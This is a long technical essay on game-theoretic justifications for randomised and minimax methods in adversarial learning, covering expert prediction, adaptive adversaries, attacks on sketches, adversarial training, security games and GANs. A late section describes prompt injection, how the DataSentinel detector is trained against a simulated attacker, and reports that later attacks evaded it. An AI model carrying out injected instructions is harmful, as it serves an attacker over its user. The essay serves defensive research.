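Suppose the defender's coin has landed heads. If the attacker is also tossing a fair coin, heads and tails have the same expected loss, so the defender has no reason either to follow the coin or to override it. Even a slight hunch that the attacker will show heads would make tails look better. But the guarantee of 1/2 covers only the policy of tossing the coin and following the result. A defender who acts on hunches is using a different policy, which an attacker who can predict the hunches can beat. Overriding the coin is safe only if the attacker cannot predict the basis for the override. This problem does not arise for a program that draws a classifier and answers at once.

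Scientists who run experiments do face it. A medical researcher may assign patients to treatment or control at random and then see that most of the older patients have ended up in one group. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model an experimenter who has to convince a sceptical audience, such as a drug regulator or the referees of a journal. The experimenter assigns $N$ participants, sees the results, and then decides whether everyone should get the treatment. The payoff is the success rate that follows. The experimenter maximises

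$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h_0}[\text{payoff}] + (1-\lambda)\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}_{h}[\text{payoff}],$$

where $h_0$ is the experimenter's own prior and $H$ is the set of priors held in the audience. The audience plays the adversary, because only its least favourable prior counts.

When λ is 1, the experimenter is an ordinary Bayesian, and some deterministic assignment is always optimal. If every data point is useful, a deterministic assignment is typically the only optimum, even when the audience has a small weight. But for any fixed λ between 0 and 1, every optimal design is random once there are enough participants. Banerjee and colleagues compare each design with someone who knows the right policy, under the least favourable prior. The best random design falls short by at most $\sqrt{1/N}$, while every deterministic design falls short by more than $(1-\lambda)\xi$, where ξ measures how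 much can depend on combinations of person and treatment that the experiment never tried. In the paper's example ξ is 1/8, so an experimenter who gives the two terms equal weight should randomise with 256 participants or more.

This result also depends on the order of moves. The audience's least favourable prior depends on the design but not on the assignment drawn. Banerjee and colleagues note that in a 2016 analysis by Maximilian Kasy, nature sees the assignment before choosing the prior, which makes randomising useless.

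The paper also considers an experimenter who makes $K$ random assignments and runs whichever one they like best. The guaranteed shortfall is then at most $2\sqrt{\ln K/N}$. With 10,000 participants, this bound is 0.043 for the best of 100 draws, compared with 0.01 for an experimenter who accepts the first draw. But with $2^N$ draws or more, the experimenter is in effect choosing the assignment, and part of the shortfall remains however many participants there are. Banerjee and colleagues add that randomising helps people with different priors to agree on a procedure "ex ante, but not ex post", since someone may well find fault with the actual assignment once they see it.

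### Why deterministic prediction fails

In repeated prediction, an adversary who knows a deterministic program can compute its next prediction and announce the opposite label, so the program makes 1,000 errors in 1,000 rounds. This gives a lower bound on the errors of every deterministic method, which is needed because upper bounds alone cannot show that randomising helps.

Compare it with two constant experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. In each round exactly one of them is wrong, so they make 1,000 errors between them and the better one makes at most 500. Every deterministic predictor can therefore end up with a regret of at least 500. Multiplicative weights with a random draw has an expected regret of at most

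$$\sqrt{\frac{1000\,\ln 2}{2}}\approx 18.6$$

on every sequence of labels, even if the adversary sees the learner's probabilities before choosing each label. Since the better expert errs at most 500 times, the learner expects fewer than 519 errors.

No learner can do much better than that. Kanade, in *Online Learning with Expert Advice*, considers an environment that tosses a fair coin in every round. If the coin sets the labels here, every learner makes 500 errors on average. But the coin will usually favour one side a little, so the better of the two constant experts makes only about 487 on average. The learner's expected regret is therefore nearly 13.

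A deterministic learner can also fail on a simple alternating sequence, without anyone reading its program. Kanade's example is follow-the-leader, which always picks the option with the smallest total loss so far. Suppose option 1 loses 0.5 in the first round and option 2 loses nothing. After that, they take turns to lose 1, starting with option 2. From the second round on, the option in the lead is always the one about to lose. Over 1,000 rounds the learner loses at least 999, while sticking with option 1 would have lost 499.5. The learner does badly because it switches completely each time the lead changes, whereas multiplicative weights moves only a little of the probability in each round.

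The learner needs a random draw only because it cannot split a yes-or-no prediction. An investor choosing among several funds can divide the money in the proportions that multiplicative weights gives, and the regret bound then holds without a random draw.

### How large the advantage can be

In this kind of prediction, randomising can at most halve the expected number of mistakes. For any randomised learner, we can build a deterministic one that always gives the randomised learner's more probable answer. Whenever the deterministic learner is wrong, the randomised one had a probability of at least 1/2 of being wrong. So the deterministic learner makes at most twice the randomised learner's expected number of mistakes.

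Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that a factor of two can determine whether a guarantee is useful. If a randomised learner is wrong 25% of the time, the matching deterministic guarantee is a 50% error rate, which anyone can achieve by guessing.

Filmus and colleagues work out exactly how much randomising helps for any given class of rules. They first assume that some rule in the class is always right. The adversary's plan can then be drawn as a tree of questions, where each answer leads to the next question and every path of answers fits at least one rule. Littlestone showed in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes as many mistakes, in the worst case, as there are levels in the largest complete tree of this kind, a number called the Littlestone dimension. For randomised learners, Filmus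 and colleagues use the average length of a path chosen by tossing a fair coin at each question. The smallest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is half that average, in whichever tree makes it largest.

A small example shows how the benefit can shrink. There is a prize behind one of three doors or behind none of them. The learner predicts whether it is behind door 1, hears the answer, and goes on to the next door until the prize turns up or the doors run out. A deterministic learner can always say no and will make at most one mistake, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The best randomised learner works backwards from the last door:

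1. At door 3, it says yes with probability 1/2 and expects half a mistake whatever the answer is.
2. At door 2, it says yes with probability 1/4. If the prize is there, it expects 3/4 of a mistake. If not, it expects 1/4 now and 1/2 at door 3, which is also 3/4.
3. At door 1, it says yes with probability 1/8, and by the same reasoning expects 7/8 of a mistake in all.

The randomised learner saves only an eighth of a mistake. It would save half a mistake with one door and about a thousandth with ten.

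The benefit is much larger when no rule is perfect. If the best rule makes $k$ mistakes and the Littlestone dimension is $d$, the best randomised learner makes, in expectation, $k$ mistakes plus a term of order $\sqrt{kd}+d$. The best deterministic learner makes about $2k$, plus terms of at most that order. So as $k$ grows, regret divided by $k$ goes to zero for the randomised learner but not for the deterministic one.

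For two experts, Filmus and colleagues give the exact optimum, when the learner knows that the better expert will make at most $k$ mistakes:

$$k+\frac{(k+\tfrac12)\binom{2k}{k}}{4^k}.$$

For $k=500$ this is about 512.6, however many rounds there are. An adversary can force 1,001 mistakes on any deterministic learner under the same conditions, so the optimal randomised learner makes slightly more than half as many.

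### What the adversary sees

All of these guarantees depend on keeping the current draw secret. In the game with two constant experts and 1,000 rounds, adversaries with different information can achieve the following against multiplicative weights:

| What the adversary sees | What the adversary can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm only | Fix all the labels in advance | Expected regret of at most 18.6 |
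| The algorithm and past draws | Choose each label after seeing all earlier predictions | Expected regret of at most 18.6 |
| The algorithm, past draws and the current draw | Announce the opposite of each prediction | 1,000 errors |

An adversary restricted to the first row is called oblivious, and one who can react to past moves is called adaptive. Against a deterministic learner, the three rows are equivalent, because anyone with the program and the labels so far can compute every prediction, including the next one.

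Seeing the past draws does not help an adversary against multiplicative weights because, as Kanade notes, the algorithm's probabilities depend only on past losses, not on which options it drew.

The order of events in a round decides whether the draw is any use. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, let the learner choose a distribution $q$, then let the adversary choose a move $z$, and only then draw the learner's move $f$. For a single round with loss $\ell(f,z)$, the learner can guarantee the amount on the left:

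$$\inf_q\,\sup_z\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim q}\,\ell(f,z)\;\;\le\;\;\inf_q\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim q}\,\sup_z\,\ell(f,z)\;=\;\inf_f\,\sup_z\,\ell(f,z).$$

If the adversary moves after the draw, the learner's loss is the middle amount, which is an average of the pure strategies' worst-case losses. The best pure strategy therefore does just as well, and the averaging argument against randomising is correct in this case. The adversarial risk of a randomised classifier has the same form as the left side.

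Shai Ben-David, Allan Borodin, Richard Karp, Gábor Tardos and Avi Wigderson proved in 1990 that the same holds over many rounds. They studied algorithms that must answer each request before the next one arrives, such as a program that decides what to drop from a computer's cache. They compared the algorithm's loss with that of the best answers in hindsight. Their strongest adversary sees each answer before making the next request. If a randomised algorithm can keep its expected loss within some multiple of the hindsight loss against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm can too.

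The proof is easiest to follow when the number of rounds and options is finite. As in chess, nothing is hidden from either side, so one side must have a winning plan. Either some deterministic algorithm meets the target whatever the requests are, or the adversary has a plan that makes every series of answers miss it. In the second case, answers chosen by coin tosses also miss the target. So if a randomised algorithm meets the target, the second case is impossible and some deterministic algorithm meets it too.

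The theorem is consistent with the success of multiplicative weights. Prediction is a game of this kind only if each label counts as part of the next request. The adversary then chooses the label after seeing the prediction, which is the case in the last row of the table.

### When the adversary reacts to past moves

Against an adaptive adversary, the bound on regret can hold without meaning what it seems to mean. Let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the learner's actions, and let the loss $f_t$ in round $t$ depend on all the actions up to then. The ordinary regret is

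$$\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second term is the loss from playing $y$ in round $t$ after the learner's own history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could obtain the total of these losses, because the adversary would have to react to the learner's original moves while the learner played $y$ in every round instead. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret in this setting.

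Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which lets the adversary react to the alternative as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The difference can be as large as the whole loss. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin to choose between actions A and B in the first round, when neither action carries a loss. If the learner picks A, the adversary gives both actions a loss of 1 in every later round, and if the learner picks B, it gives both a loss of 0. The ordinary regret is zero because the two actions always have the same loss within each round. But over 1,000 rounds the learner's expected loss is 499.5, while always playing B would have led to no loss.

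An adversary can do this to any learner by punishing an action that the learner might play in the first round, so no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Small ordinary regret can even be a bad sign. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that has little regret only because it repeatedly causes the adversary to give every action a high loss, which makes all the alternatives look equally bad.

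The learner has a remedy against an adversary with a short memory. If the losses depend only on the current action and the previous $m$, the learner can repeat each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and update its probabilities only between blocks. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that action. This turns an ordinary regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ into a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

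When every round is the same matrix game, a learner with small ordinary regret still loses little more than the value of the game, even if the adversary adapts throughout. The further guarantee, that the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed choice against a weaker opponent, becomes doubtful because an opponent who reacts might have played quite differently against that choice.

### When answers reveal the secret

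Revealing past draws is harmless if the learner makes a fresh draw each time, but many systems make one random choice and keep using it. Linear sketches are a well-studied example. A sketch compresses a long list of $n$ numbers $x$, such as a shop's sales of each product, into a much shorter list $Ax$, where $A$ is a random matrix with $r$ rows. The system uses $Ax$ to estimate quantities such as the length of $x$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The estimate is very likely to be good for any $x$ chosen without knowledge of $A$.

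Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, ask what happens when someone chooses new inputs after seeing earlier answers. One of their examples is a trader whose orders depend on a sketch of the stock market, and a rival who watches those orders and places others to mislead the trader. In their attack, the attacker never sees $A$ or the sketches, only whether the system calls each input long or short:

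1. Send many random inputs and keep the ones that the system calls long. The system sees only the part of an input that lies in the space spanned by the rows of $A$, so these inputs tend to have slightly more of their length in that space.
2. Compute the direction that the kept inputs have most in common. Each input says very little about $A$, but together they give a direction that lies almost entirely in the row space.
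3. Repeat the process with inputs that avoid the directions already found, until only a few directions of the row space are left.
4. Send inputs that avoid all the directions found. The system now sees too little of each input to judge its length, and it gets a constant fraction of them wrong.

The attack works on every linear sketch unless $A$ has nearly as many rows as $x$ has entries, in which case the sketch hardly compresses $x$. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries the attack needs grows only as a power of $r$. The attack still works if the system has unlimited computing power or adds fresh randomness to its answers.

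The secret lasts longer when each answer reveals less about it. The simplest defence is to use a new matrix for every query, but storage then grows in proportion to the number of queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method, due to Hassidim and colleagues, that needs less storage. It keeps about $\sqrt t$ independent sketches to handle $t$ adaptive queries and combines their answers, so about 1,000 sketches are enough for a million queries. Other defences add noise to the answers, using methods from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what answers reveal about the underlying data.

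For estimating lengths, Cohen and Stemmer (2026) prove in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that no defence of a fixed matrix can do much better than this. At constant accuracy, a sketch with $k$ rows can handle a number of queries exponential in $k$ if they are chosen in advance. If an attacker adapts the queries to the answers, $k^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to break any such sketch, and known defences withstand roughly that many. The attack works even if the system knows the attacker's program and the whole history of the exchange, and changes its randomised rule after every query. It produces a run of queries on which nearly half the answers are wrong, about as many as if the system had chosen between "long" and "short" by tossing a coin.

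## Where the justification fails for neural networks

The guarantees for multiplicative weights hold because the losses in its game are the learner's actual mistakes and the theorem covers the procedure people run. Training a neural network usually breaks both conditions. Gradient methods cannot reduce a network's mistakes directly, so researchers train it on a substitute loss. The theorems about repeated games cover an average of many strategies, but practitioners keep a single network. In security problems, the opponent often also has aims other than increasing the learner's loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum and its equilibrium may not protect either player.

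### A smooth stand-in for error

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a zero-sum game with a smooth loss, although the natural loss for that game is the classification error. Gradient methods cannot use the classification error because a tiny change to the weights or pixels almost never changes the predicted label, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

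Cross-entropy is a sound choice of loss for ordinary training. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. Dividing the loss by 0.69 therefore gives an upper bound on the error, and a learner who lowers the loss far enough must also lower the error.

The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound on a quantity need not raise the quantity itself. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example. With ten classes, suppose the attacker can turn an image into either of two versions:

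| | Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Version B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks version A and misses the adversarial example. This could not happen with only two classes, because the version with the lowest probability for the correct label would also be the most likely to be misclassified.

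A low enough worst-case loss proves that a network is robust, because if the cross-entropy stays below 0.69 for every alteration within the budget, the network labels all of them correctly. Robey and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the substitute loss voids all guarantees about the trained network's robustness. But the bound that the loss places on mistakes can be very loose. Version A contributes 2.21 to the loss without being a mistake, more than three times the least that a mistake can contribute. A real attack also finds only an approximate maximum, so in practice the worst-case loss is unknown.

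Their remedy is to give the two players different objectives. Let $s_j(x)$ be the network's score for label $j$ on input $x$. The learner solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\,\left[s_j(x+\delta)-s_y(x+\delta)\right].$$

For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the alteration that raises that label's score furthest above the correct label's, then keeps the alteration with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the alteration is an adversarial example. If even the largest possible difference is not positive, no adversarial example exists. In the table, this attacker picks version B. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the altered image, but the attacker now maximises a difference between scores, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

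Robey and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255 and tested it with five attacks. Under the most damaging attack, ordinary adversarial training peaked at 43.6% robust accuracy and fell to 39.5% by the end of training, a decline known as robust overfitting. The new method peaked at 44.3% and ended at 44.1%. Ordinary training stopped at its peak is therefore less than one percentage point worse than the new method, which has to run a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels.

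The corrected objective also makes a strong attack for testing defences. On nine leading defended networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of those from the standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, and it used far less computation. An older attack that also goes through the wrong labels was equally strong or very slightly stronger on all nine, so the people who test defences had already largely corrected this mistake.

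Robey and colleagues' claim that the substitute loss causes robust overfitting is less certain. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also analyses adversarial training as a game, but attributes robust overfitting to networks memorising fragile features of the training images once the learning rate drops. The experiment cannot show whether the loss is the cause, because the new attack differs from the old one in both strength and objective.

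### Equilibria that do not protect

The protection that equilibrium strategies give in zero-sum games does not extend to games in general. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two servers, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender loses 10 if an attack on server A succeeds and 1 if an attack on server B succeeds, but the attacker gains 1 from either.

In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender guards each server half the time and the attacker attacks A with probability 1/11. The defender's expected loss is 10/11. But the attacker gains 1/2 on average from either server, so they could attack A every time without gaining any less, and the defender's expected loss would then be 5. The minimax strategy is to guard A with probability 10/11, which limits the expected loss to 10/11 whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium strategy doesn't provide this limit because its probabilities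 make the attacker indifferent between the servers, so they depend on the attacker's gains and not on the defender's losses.

A game can also have several equilibria. In a zero-sum game they all have the same value, and *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that the players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. This is not true of every game. Drivers are in equilibrium if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if some keep left and others keep right.

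Some games that are not zero-sum still keep the protection. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a defender who has to tell attackers from honest users by their behaviour. An attacker earns a larger reward by behaving more aggressively, and keeps it even if caught. An attacker who is caught loses a fixed amount, and the defender gains the same amount. The game is not zero-sum because the defender also loses something with every false alarm, and nobody gains what the defender loses.

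Here is a small case. An account can have light, medium or heavy activity, which is worth 1, 2 or 3 to an attacker. Of the honest users, 70% are light, 20% medium and 10% heavy, and there are eight honest users for every attacker. Catching an attacker is worth 4 and a false alarm costs 1. In equilibrium the defender draws one of three rules:

- with probability 1/2, flag nobody
- with probability 1/4, flag only heavy accounts
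- with probability 1/4, flag medium and heavy accounts

A medium account is therefore flagged a quarter of the time and a heavy one half the time. After the expected penalty for being caught, the attacker makes 1 at every level. False alarms add 0.8 per attacker to the defender's loss, bringing it to 1.8 whichever level the attacker chooses. The best fixed rule flags only heavy accounts, but an attacker who knows this will choose medium activity, and the defender will lose 2.8 in total.

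Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in general, the defender should mix thresholds in this way, and that the equilibrium strategy has the best possible worst case. This is because the attacker can't influence the defender's loss from false alarms. Adding that loss to the attacker's gains would make the game zero-sum without changing which attack is best against any given defence, so the original game and the zero-sum game have the same equilibria.

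The protection disappears if the defender's loss from an attack differs from the attacker's reward. Suppose the defender loses 10 from a heavy attack and everything else stays the same. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that such a change does not affect the equilibrium strategies. But an attacker now causes a loss of 8.8 by always choosing heavy activity, which is still no worse for them than the alternatives. Flagging every heavy account would have limited the loss to 6.8.

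The model suits malicious phone apps, which can make money before an app store removes them, but not an ordinary spam filter, because a spammer earns nothing from a message the filter blocks.

Attackers also make mistakes, and outside zero-sum games these can hurt the defender. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who places decoys in a computer network. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker sees them before choosing a target. The standard solution assumes that the attacker always picks the best target, breaking ties in the defender's favour. The paper instead has the attacker choose target $j$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_j}$, where $U_j$ is the attacker's expected gain. The choices go from nearly random to nearly perfect as λ increases. In a network of eight machines, the attacker did the most damage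 at an intermediate λ.

Ties between targets caused most of the problems. In a network of 16 machines, the standard solution made five targets equally attractive, and the defender's predicted score was −76.9. The defender actually scored about −77.4 against simulated attackers, who divided their attacks among the five. When Rahman and colleagues rated the same vulnerabilities on an older severity scale, the predicted score was −63 and the actual score was about −80.

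A defence designed for imperfect attackers beat the standard one in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender was wrong about λ. In the first version of the larger network, however, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from 25 other variants of the game, each with its own scale. Against attackers who nearly always picked the best target, the new defence did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points. All the attackers were simulated, so the results show how fragile the standard solution is but not how real intruders choose targets.

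### Procedures that do not settle

Even in a zero-sum game with the right losses, a learner may never reach the equilibrium. In matching pennies, let the defender show heads with probability $1/2+x$ and the attacker with probability $1/2+y$. The defender's expected loss is then

$$\tfrac12+2xy.$$

Suppose the players take turns adjusting their probabilities by small gradient steps. The defender subtracts $0.1y$ from $x$, and the attacker then adds $0.1x$ to $y$. If the defender starts with heads 90% of the time and the attacker with a fair coin, the two probabilities circle around 1/2 about once every 63 steps without converging to it. The defender's probability of heads keeps swinging between roughly 90% and 10%. Over 1,000 steps, however, both players' average probabilities are within 0.01 of 1/2.

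Learning procedures with small regret can behave in the same way. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 result by Panayotis Mertikopoulos and colleagues on a family of such procedures that includes multiplicative weights. When both players use procedures from this family, their strategies can cycle forever even though the averages of those strategies approach an equilibrium.

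The guarantee for averages is easy to use with mixed strategies, because the average of several mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy that the learner can play. But averaging the weights of neural networks can produce a network whose output is not the average of theirs. For example, a network with output $w_1w_2x$ outputs $x$ when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging these two settings makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. To use the guarantee, a learner would have to save the networks from the whole training run and draw one at random for each prediction. Practitioners normally keep only the last network or the best so far, and the theorem does not cover either choice.

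Balcan and colleagues also show that adversarial training can fail to settle in a game that has a perfectly good equilibrium. Their learner is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. Suppose one feature averages +0.2 in the first class and −0.2 in the second, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.5:

1. The learner gives the feature a positive weight, since high values suggest the first class.
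2. The attacker lowers it by 0.5 in the first class and raises it by 0.5 in the second, so the averages become −0.3 and +0.3.
3. The learner refits the classifier to the altered data and gives the feature a negative weight.
4. The attacker now shifts the feature the other way. The averages become +0.7 and −0.7, and the learner goes back to a positive weight.

In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.2, which makes the two averages equal, and the learner gives the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their setting, and that its classifier is unique and ignores every feature the attacker can neutralise. They also prove that the alternating procedure never converges if there are enough of these features and the learner penalises large weights strongly enough.

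A linear classifier can avoid this problem because a simple formula gives the worst alteration for any set of weights. A learner who minimises a loss that includes this formula takes the attacker's reply into account in advance and arrives at a robust classifier. Deep networks have no such formula. However, the theorem applies to a learner who refits completely to each set of altered data. Adversarial training in practice takes one small step before attacking again, which should make the reversals smaller. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* compares the reversals to robust overfitting, since in both cases the learner fits features that the attacker can overturn, but it also notes that existing work on the equilibria of adversarial training covers only toy models.

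Min-max problems are hard in general because they include ordinary minimisation, as the special case in which the adversary's choice makes no difference, and finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function is already hard. In ordinary minimisation people settle for a point that no small change improves, and gradient descent finds one fairly quickly. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2020 that if constraints link the two players' choices in a min-max problem, any method that uses only the function's values and slopes may need exponentially many of them to find the corresponding point. No gradient method can therefore be fast on every min-max problem. The theorem does not settle the case of adversarial training, because there the attacker's budget does not depend on the network's weights.

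### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, show how a game can be useful for analysis without justifying anything. Ian Goodfellow and seven co-authors introduced them in 2014 as a way to produce realistic data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given image $x$ is real. They play the zero-sum game

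$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

If real images have density $p(x)$ and generated ones $q(x)$, the best discriminator outputs $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. For example, it outputs 3/4 where real images are three times as common as generated ones. Putting this into the objective gives $-\ln 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The divergence is zero only when they are the same, so the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The discriminator's best response is then to output 1/2 every time, and neither player can gain by changing alone.

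This argument identifies the generator's target. But a GAN has no opponent outside the training program, and the people who use its images do not suffer the losses in the game. A guarantee against the worst possible discriminator is of little use to them; they need training to produce a good generator.

The equilibrium argument also assumes that the generator can copy the data exactly. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) notes that a generator trained on a finite set of images would do this by reproducing them, which is undesirable. Practical designs limit the generator in ways that prevent such copying, and the game may then have no equilibrium.

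In one of their simple cases, the data are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator takes noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and can shift or shrink it but not stretch it. The game is the Wasserstein GAN, a common variant in which the discriminator gives each number a score, and the slope of the score can be at most 1. The discriminator maximises the average score of real numbers minus the average score of generated ones, and the generator minimises this difference.

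The generator that comes closest to the data leaves the noise unchanged. Real numbers are still more spread out than generated ones, so the best discriminator against this generator scores each number by its distance from zero. The generator could then do better by shifting all its numbers far to one side, although the discriminator would change its scores in response and remove the gain. In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the generator must be the one with the best worst case, which here is the one that leaves the noise unchanged. Since that generator can improve against the discriminator's best reply, the game has no equilibrium.

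However, an equilibrium can exist even if the generator does not copy the data exactly. If the generator's numbers are always more spread out than the data, the best discriminator gives higher scores to numbers near zero, and the generator cannot improve its score by moving away.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained GANs. They trained three standard kinds on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities, with 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six experiments the objective improved rapidly, while the images lost all their quality.

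The GANs had therefore produced good images without being at an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) calls the reason GANs can do this an open problem. Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust a little before the payoffs are calculated, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. They prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is always part of such an equilibrium. This describes the outcome of training better than a Nash equilibrium does, but the justification for using GANs is still that they produce good images.

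### A prompt-injection detector trained as a game

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a web page it has to summarise. The model may then carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector for such text by minimax. A second language model receives an instruction to repeat a secret key, followed by the text under inspection. If the key is missing from the output, the detector flags the text, because an instruction in it has presumably distracted the model. Liu and colleagues deliberately make the second model easy to distract so that it reacts more reliably to injected instructions.

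Let $P_g(k\mid x)$ be the probability that the detecting model $g$ returns the key $k$ when it reads the text $x$, and let $P_f(e\mid x)$ be the probability that the application's own model $f$ carries out the injected task $e$. Leaving out the averages over many texts and tasks, the training problem is

$$\min_g\left[\max_{x_c}\left(\ln P_g(k\mid x_c)+\alpha\ln P_f(e\mid x_c)\right)-\beta\ln P_g(k\mid x)\right],$$

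where $x_c$ is a text containing an injection, $x$ is a clean text, and α and β are weights. The attacker wants the key to come back and the injected task to succeed. The detecting model should lose the key when it reads $x_c$ and return it when it reads $x$. The last term penalises false alarms. As in the game with light, medium and heavy accounts, the attacker has no influence over it, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

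The substitute loss is also a weak point for the defender. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so making the key a million times less likely improves the average loss equally whether the detector already flags the text or misses it. A detector with a low training loss can therefore still miss many injections.

Liu and colleagues solve the problem only approximately. They optimise the attacker and the detector in turn for three rounds, with 10 steps for the attacker and 500 for the detector in each round. The simulated attacker knows the secret key, which a real one would not. But in each round it has only one injected task, and it can vary only a short string added to every text. They acknowledge that this restriction may weaken the attacker.

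They tested the detector on seven tasks, including summarising and spam detection. It flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. They also optimised new attacks against the detector, knowing everything about it except the key. On six of the tasks, it missed at most 6% of these attacks, while a version trained without the simulated attacker missed between 16% and 43%. Training against the simulated attacker therefore helped with the attacks they tried.

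In the seventh task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the detector missed 87% of the attacks. The injected task was of the same kind, so the attacker could change the answer without inserting any instruction, as in the old problem of adversarial examples. The detector looks only for instructions, so it can miss such changes.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) later showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that new attacks could consistently evade DataSentinel. They blame the detector's basic design, which depends on a model that obeys injected instructions, and argue that training the model to be easier to distract made the weakness worse. If they are right, the justification failed because it assumed that the equilibrium strategy carries a useful guarantee. Perfect play would yield only the best detector of this design, which could still be weak.

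## Whether the adversarial examples game has an equilibrium

A justification that appeals to equilibrium play also needs an equilibrium to exist. Published theorems seem to conflict on whether one exists in the game between a classifier and an attacker who alters its inputs. Some researchers have proved that there is no equilibrium when both players are deterministic, while others have found one in which the learner uses a single fixed classifier.

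### An attacker who pays for each move

Pinot and colleagues study classifiers that choose between two labels, positive and negative, by taking the sign of a continuous score. The attacker may move each input by at most ε and pays for moving it. For a classifier $h$ and an attack φ, the attacker maximises, and the learner minimises,

$$R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $R(h,\phi)$ is the error on the altered data, and the penalty $\Omega(\phi)$ is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them. The learner doesn't actually benefit from the attacker's penalty, but including it doesn't change the learner's best reply, because the penalty is fixed for any given attack.

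Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes are equally common. The positives follow a bell curve centred at +1 and the negatives one centred at −1, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.5 and pays λ for every input moved. The natural classifier answers "positive" to the right of 0, and it errs on 15.9% of unaltered inputs. The players' best replies then chase each other:

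1. The attacker moves only the positives between 0 and 0.5 and the negatives between −0.5 and 0, pushing each across the boundary. All other inputs are either out of reach or already misclassified, so moving them would cost something and gain nothing. The error rises to 30.9%.
2. No positives are left between 0 and 0.5. That strip now holds only negatives, some of which were there all along. The learner therefore relabels it as negative, and relabels the strip from −0.5 to 0 as positive. Against the same attack, the error falls to 6.7%.
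3. The attacker switches to a new attack. With the labels swapped, every positive below 1 and every negative above −1 is either misclassified already or within reach of a strip where it will be. The error rises to 50%.

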